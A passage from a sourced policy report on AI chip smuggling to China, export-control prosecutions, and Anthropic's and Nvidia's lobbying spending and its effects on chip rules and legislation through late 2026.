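The smugglers' method is more relevant than the chips they smuggled. Distributors in Korea required buyers to confirm that they were the final user and to promise not to re-export. The Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs* reports that the smugglers got round this by working with a genuine telecoms equipment maker, which ordered more chips than it needed. They sent the surplus to China by air in small packages labelled as samples. The Diffusion Rule would have relied on a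 similar signed promise for purchases under 1,700 H100s, so the case supports Anthropic's worry about that threshold.

The second case did involve AI servers. Anthropic, citing Reuters, wrote that Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions* (2025) describes an allegation that firms fraudulently supplied servers to Malaysia. Three men were charged with deceiving Dell and Super Micro, two American server makers, about where the machines would end up. Free Malaysia Today's *S’pore says server fraud involves US$390mil of transactions* (2025) attributes the DeepSeek link to Singapore's media, so Anthropic had presented a press report as an allegation by prosecutors.

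The case has since grown, and by 13 November 2026 Singapore had charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The latest charges concern 917 servers that two companies bought in 41 transactions. Prosecutors accuse Alan Wei, who used to run three of the companies, of conspiring to tell suppliers falsely that his group would be the end user. Wei faces 11 charges and is contesting all of them, Alkhatib reported in July in *Nvidia chips case* (2026).

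These are charges of fraud and money laundering under Singaporean law. Prosecutors must prove that someone lied to the suppliers, but they don't have to prove that the servers reached China. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the servers had gone to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown destination.

### American prosecutions

Better evidence of smuggling emerged in the United States after the "tall tales" exchange. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The Wire China, citing his plea agreement, reports that he had arranged to buy more than 7,000 of the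 chips from the computer maker Lenovo. Lenovo says that Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork, and there is no sign in the court documents that it took part in the smuggling.

Two other cases are smaller. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in November 2025 over chips worth millions of dollars that allegedly went through Malaysia and Thailand. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three more people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship through Thailand, according to the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

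The largest case also dates from March 2026. Prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside "fixer", Ting-Wei Sun. The indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, describes a scheme with several steps:

1. A company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Super Micro and claimed to be the end user.
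2. Super Micro shipped them to Taiwan and then on to the company.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to fool Super Micro's auditors and, later, Commerce Department inspectors. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers between boxes and machines.

The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleges that at least $510 million of servers were diverted to China between late April and mid-May 2025. It gives no figure for other periods, though news reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled. Nvidia issued its "tall tales" statement in the middle of the April-May period. The timing of the shipments fits Anthropic's warning that buyers would rush to beat the rule's 15 May deadline, though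 the Justice Department did not explain the surge in its announcement.

Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. That week, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

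Huang kept denying there was a problem. In a letter to Nvidia released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted his claim that "[t]here's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and cited Bloomberg reports from 17 May and 20 November 2025. The November report appeared the day the Justice Department announced its four arrests.

In May Huang had argued that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons and won't fit in a backpack. This is a good answer to the lobster story, but smugglers can send a server by ordinary freight if they lie about its destination. Nvidia also has a legal reason to be careful about what it concedes, because under BIS guidance a seller that proceeds despite unexplained warning signs risks liability as though it had known about the violation. None of these prosecutions accuses Nvidia of taking part.

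### How many chips reached China

Court cases cover only the smugglers who got caught, so the total has to be estimated. In a June 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence is mostly press reports and sellers' own claims.

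Warren's letter cites two other estimates. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in the three months after the US tightened controls that April. If the Super Micro allegations are right, one network accounted for about half of that within a few weeks, so the newspaper's figure may well be too low. Culper Research, a short-seller, alleged that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in the year to January 2026. That figure includes both smuggling and sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries, some of which may be legal, and Culper has a reason to overestimate because it profits if Nvidia's share price falls.

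In its comment, Anthropic put legal H20 shipments to China in 2024 at 1 million chips. Those chips have about as much raw computing power as 150,000 H100s. Under CNAS's central estimate, smuggling would have added nearly as much if every smuggled chip were an H100. Some were older A100s, which are less than a third as powerful, so smuggling probably added less. Legal sales may therefore have supplied more computing power than smuggling, which would make Anthropic's request to restrict the H20 at least as important as its requests about third countries.

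Anthropic was right that AI chips were reaching China illegally on a large scale, and the guilty pleas put that beyond reasonable dispute. CNAS's central estimate is higher than Amodei's guess of tens of thousands of chips, but far below the millions he thought the most powerful AI would need.

It is less clear whether the Diffusion Rule would have stopped the smugglers. Most of Southeast Asia was in Tier 2, where a company placing orders as large as those in the Super Micro case would have needed a licence. At the H100 price Anthropic used, a Tier 2 country's cap through 2027 came to about $1.2 billion, less than half of what that one company spent. The rule would have made this scheme much harder if licensing officers had seen through the false paperwork. Lowering the 1,700-chip threshold, as Anthropic wanted, would not have affected orders that large. Hsu bought his chips in the United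 States, and exporting them to China was already illegal, so catching him depended on enforcement. The additional BIS funding Anthropic requested would have helped with that.

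## What Anthropic spent on lobbying and what the campaign changed

American companies that employ their own lobbyists must report to Congress every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. They report their total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000, the issues their lobbyists raised, and the parts of government they contacted. They don't have to divide the spending by issue or state which side they took. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore say how much it spent lobbying on chip controls, although the totals set an upper limit.

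### Anthropic's reports

These are the totals from Anthropic's own reports, collected by Legilist, a website that tracks lobbying records.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $100,000 | $360,000 |
| April to June | $150,000 | $920,000 |
| July to September | $220,000 | $1,010,000 |
| October to December | $250,000 | $840,000 |
| **Year** | **$720,000** | **$3,130,000** |

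Anthropic first reported $910,000 in lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2025 and later amended the figure. Its lobbying spending for the year was more than four times the 2024 total.

Anthropic lobbied on many subjects besides chips. The second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed by Anthropic's lobbyist Rachel Appleton, lists the Diffusion Rule alongside the AI provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, government procurement, cybersecurity and energy. The third-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025) adds executive orders on AI education, data-centre permits and "woke AI". It also has a separate entry for export controls, on which Anthropic contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department.

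Anthropic kept listing the Diffusion Rule in its lobbying reports after BIS withdrew it in May. There was still reason to lobby on the rule, because BIS had promised a replacement and left most of the old text in the regulations until November 2026. The GAIN AI Act first appears in the third-quarter report, as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. The fourth-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists the House version.

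Much of the campaign falls outside these reports. The Act does not count published articles, testimony to congressional committees or comments invited by an agency as lobbying contacts. The reports therefore leave out Amodei's essays, Chhabra's Senate testimony and the April comment on the rule, which are the most detailed statements of what Anthropic wanted.

The Washington Examiner gives higher figures of $1.18 million for the third quarter of 2025, $1.1 million for the fourth, and just over $5.1 million since 2023. Anthropic's own reports, which begin in 2024, add up to $3.85 million. The difference of about $1.25 million is almost exactly what the newspaper says Anthropic paid outside lobbying firms, with nearly $1 million going to Acquia Group and Continental Strategy and about $250,000 to Tower 19.

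A client's reported lobbying total must include the fees it pays outside firms and the share of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying, according to Ropes & Gray's *Congress Issues New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009). Outside firms also report those fees in their own filings, and the Examiner appears to have counted them twice. The $210,000 it gives for 2023 was not counted twice, because Anthropic had not yet begun filing its own reports. Adding that amount to Anthropic's totals gives about $4.06 million through the end of 2025.

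### What Nvidia spent

Nvidia reported spending $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, according to *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026). That is about 60 percent more than Anthropic spent. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts Nvidia's 2024 spending at $640,000, so Nvidia's spending also grew faster than Anthropic's. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* reports that Nvidia's spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third, when the GAIN AI Act was before the Senate.

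The two companies' totals may not be strictly comparable. In early 2026 Nvidia was using a definition of lobbying from the tax code, while Anthropic used the narrower one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Companies that choose the tax definition must include state, local and grassroots lobbying, according to *New Joint Congressional Guidance Applies to Upcoming July 2009 Lobbying Disclosures* (2009). If Nvidia also used the tax definition in 2025, its federal lobbying spending was somewhat lower than $4.97 million.

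In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* described a much larger effort, costing nearly $10.5 million, to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct it through the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member.

Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of this in the filings. *Jensen Huang*, a critical profile from the campaign group Revolving Door Project, puts the association's 2025 lobbying spending at $1.82 million. Adding Nvidia's $4.97 million gives about $6.8 million, which leaves the same $3.7 million gap. Even $6.8 million would overstate what Nvidia spent lobbying for access to China, because it covers every subject the two organisations lobbied on, includes other chipmakers' money, and may count part of Nvidia's dues twice.

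Neither company spent much by its own standards. Nvidia's lobbying for all of 2025 cost about a tenth of one percent of the $4.6 billion it earned from H20s in a single quarter. Access probably mattered more than spending, and Nvidia had a large advantage in access. Sources told CBS News that Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lobbying disclosures list the departments a company contacted, but not how often it contacted them or which officials it spoke to.

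### The rule and the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of the Diffusion Rule two weeks after Anthropic had asked the agency not to pause it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Nvidia had been making similar arguments since January.

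The rule would probably have been withdrawn even if Nvidia had not opposed it. The administration was hostile to Biden's AI policies, which Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, called "ill-conceived and counterproductive" in the announcement of the withdrawal. Governments in Tier 2 also had good reason to complain.

BIS issued guidance that day on how companies could protect their supply chains against diversion, and warned of the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese AI models. This partly addressed Anthropic's concerns, but the guidance did not cap what a Tier 2 country could buy.

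The only decision that matched Anthropic's request came in April 2025, when the government restricted the H20 chip the month after Anthropic asked it to. The leaders of the House committee on China had already urged the White House to consider restricting the chip in January, soon after DeepSeek released R1. Anthropic may have strengthened the case, but there is no good evidence that it changed the outcome.

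The victory lasted three months. The government reversed its decision within days of a July meeting between Huang and Trump, which suggests that Huang helped to change Trump's mind. Lutnick, though, publicly linked the reversal to negotiations with China over rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. Both explanations can be true, because a president looking for something to offer Beijing would have found Nvidia's request convenient.

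### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

There is stronger evidence that Nvidia's lobbying influenced the outcome of the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, which would have helped Anthropic directly. Congress left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Nvidia had lobbied for the bill to be left out, with the support of the White House.

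A year later the bill's Senate sponsor, Jim Banks, told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. The $5 million is roughly Nvidia's entire reported lobbying for 2025, so Banks overstated what it spent on one bill. White House opposition may have mattered more than Nvidia's spending, since the president has to sign the defence bill. Their effects are hard to separate because the White House and Nvidia were asking for the same thing.

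Trump announced on 8 December that he would allow H200 sales to China, six days after Chhabra urged senators to prevent them. BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 by replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) lists the conditions: a 25 percent tariff, a 50 percent cap on volume, third-party testing and customer checks.

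CBS News presents Nvidia's lobbying as having overridden national security concerns. Nvidia wanted the decision and had the access to argue for it. But the tariff also gave the government a financial reason to approve the sales, and Trump had already shown with the H20 that he was willing to relax chip controls in exchange for other things. Whatever the motives, Anthropic failed to prevent the approval of a chip far more powerful than the one it first opposed.

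### Back to Congress

Amodei made his Davos comparison with nuclear weapons five days after the H200 rule took effect, and the administration kept the rule.

Anthropic then lobbied Congress more heavily. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 lists the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to give Congress a say over advanced chip sales to China. Anthropic spent $1.56 million that quarter and $1.97 million the next, while Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic's total for those six months was more than it spent in all of 2025.

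Chip policy doesn't explain all of that increase. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company's models went offline while it negotiated. Anthropic would have hired more lobbyists to deal with these problems even without its chip campaign.

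Banks, who also sponsored the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, got it into the Senate's 2027 defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Two related bills joined it. The table compares their main provisions as of early December, based on Faisal, with what Anthropic had asked for in 2025.

| Bill | What it would do | Anthropic's related request |
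|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad | Refuse exports of H200-class chips; restrict remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad | Act against smuggling |
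| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, with 150 days for allies to align their rules | Tighten controls on chipmaking machines |

The package covers most of what Chhabra recommended, with one large gap. Its 18-month ban on Blackwell chips would not cover the H200, the previous-generation chip he had asked senators to stop. BIS could keep approving H200 licences, though Congress could block individual ones. BIS doesn't currently allow direct exports of Blackwell chips to China, so the ban would mainly stop this administration or the next from allowing them.

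In September the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked Congress to remove all three bills. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic supported the bills and left the association in protest. Until then, Anthropic's dues had helped fund the association.

The departure made Anthropic's position obvious, but Banks had already added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate bill two months earlier, so the departure can't explain its inclusion. The three bills also had wide support beyond Anthropic, including from members of both parties in the House Foreign Affairs Committee and from the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass. Curi also reports that the White House gave technical help with the text, though it had opposed the GAIN AI Act.

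In late September, Nvidia and its rival AMD were still pressing the White House and senior Commerce officials to have the provisions removed or weakened, according to Mills, who cites Politico. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) notes that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

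### Huang before the Senate

In November a scandal weakened Nvidia's position. News organisations reported that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and that American intelligence officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and advocates told The Straits Times that the news made chip legislation more likely (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). Nvidia removed Huang as chief executive and then reinstated him. By the end of the month, federal investigators were investigating whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms (Nash, *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026).

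On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia, which had dismissed Anthropic's warnings as "tall tales" nineteen months earlier, had complied with the export controls. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), it was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were reaching China through smuggling.

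The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, publicly backed the chip bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the package needed before it could go into the defence bill. His opening statement was about national security being "jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The smuggling cases and the scandal are much more obvious reasons for his support than anything Anthropic did. Anthropic had argued for measures like these for nearly two years, which may have helped get them drafted by the time the politics changed, but such influence is very hard to measure.

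As of 5 December 2026 the three bills are not law. Congressional leaders have agreed to include them in the defence bill and are expected to release its text within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills seem likely to become law.

The H200 remains legal to export to China with a licence, but Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling it there. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. According to Mills, the research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, with Huawei taking around half the market. The decline is due partly to American controls and partly to Beijing telling Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.
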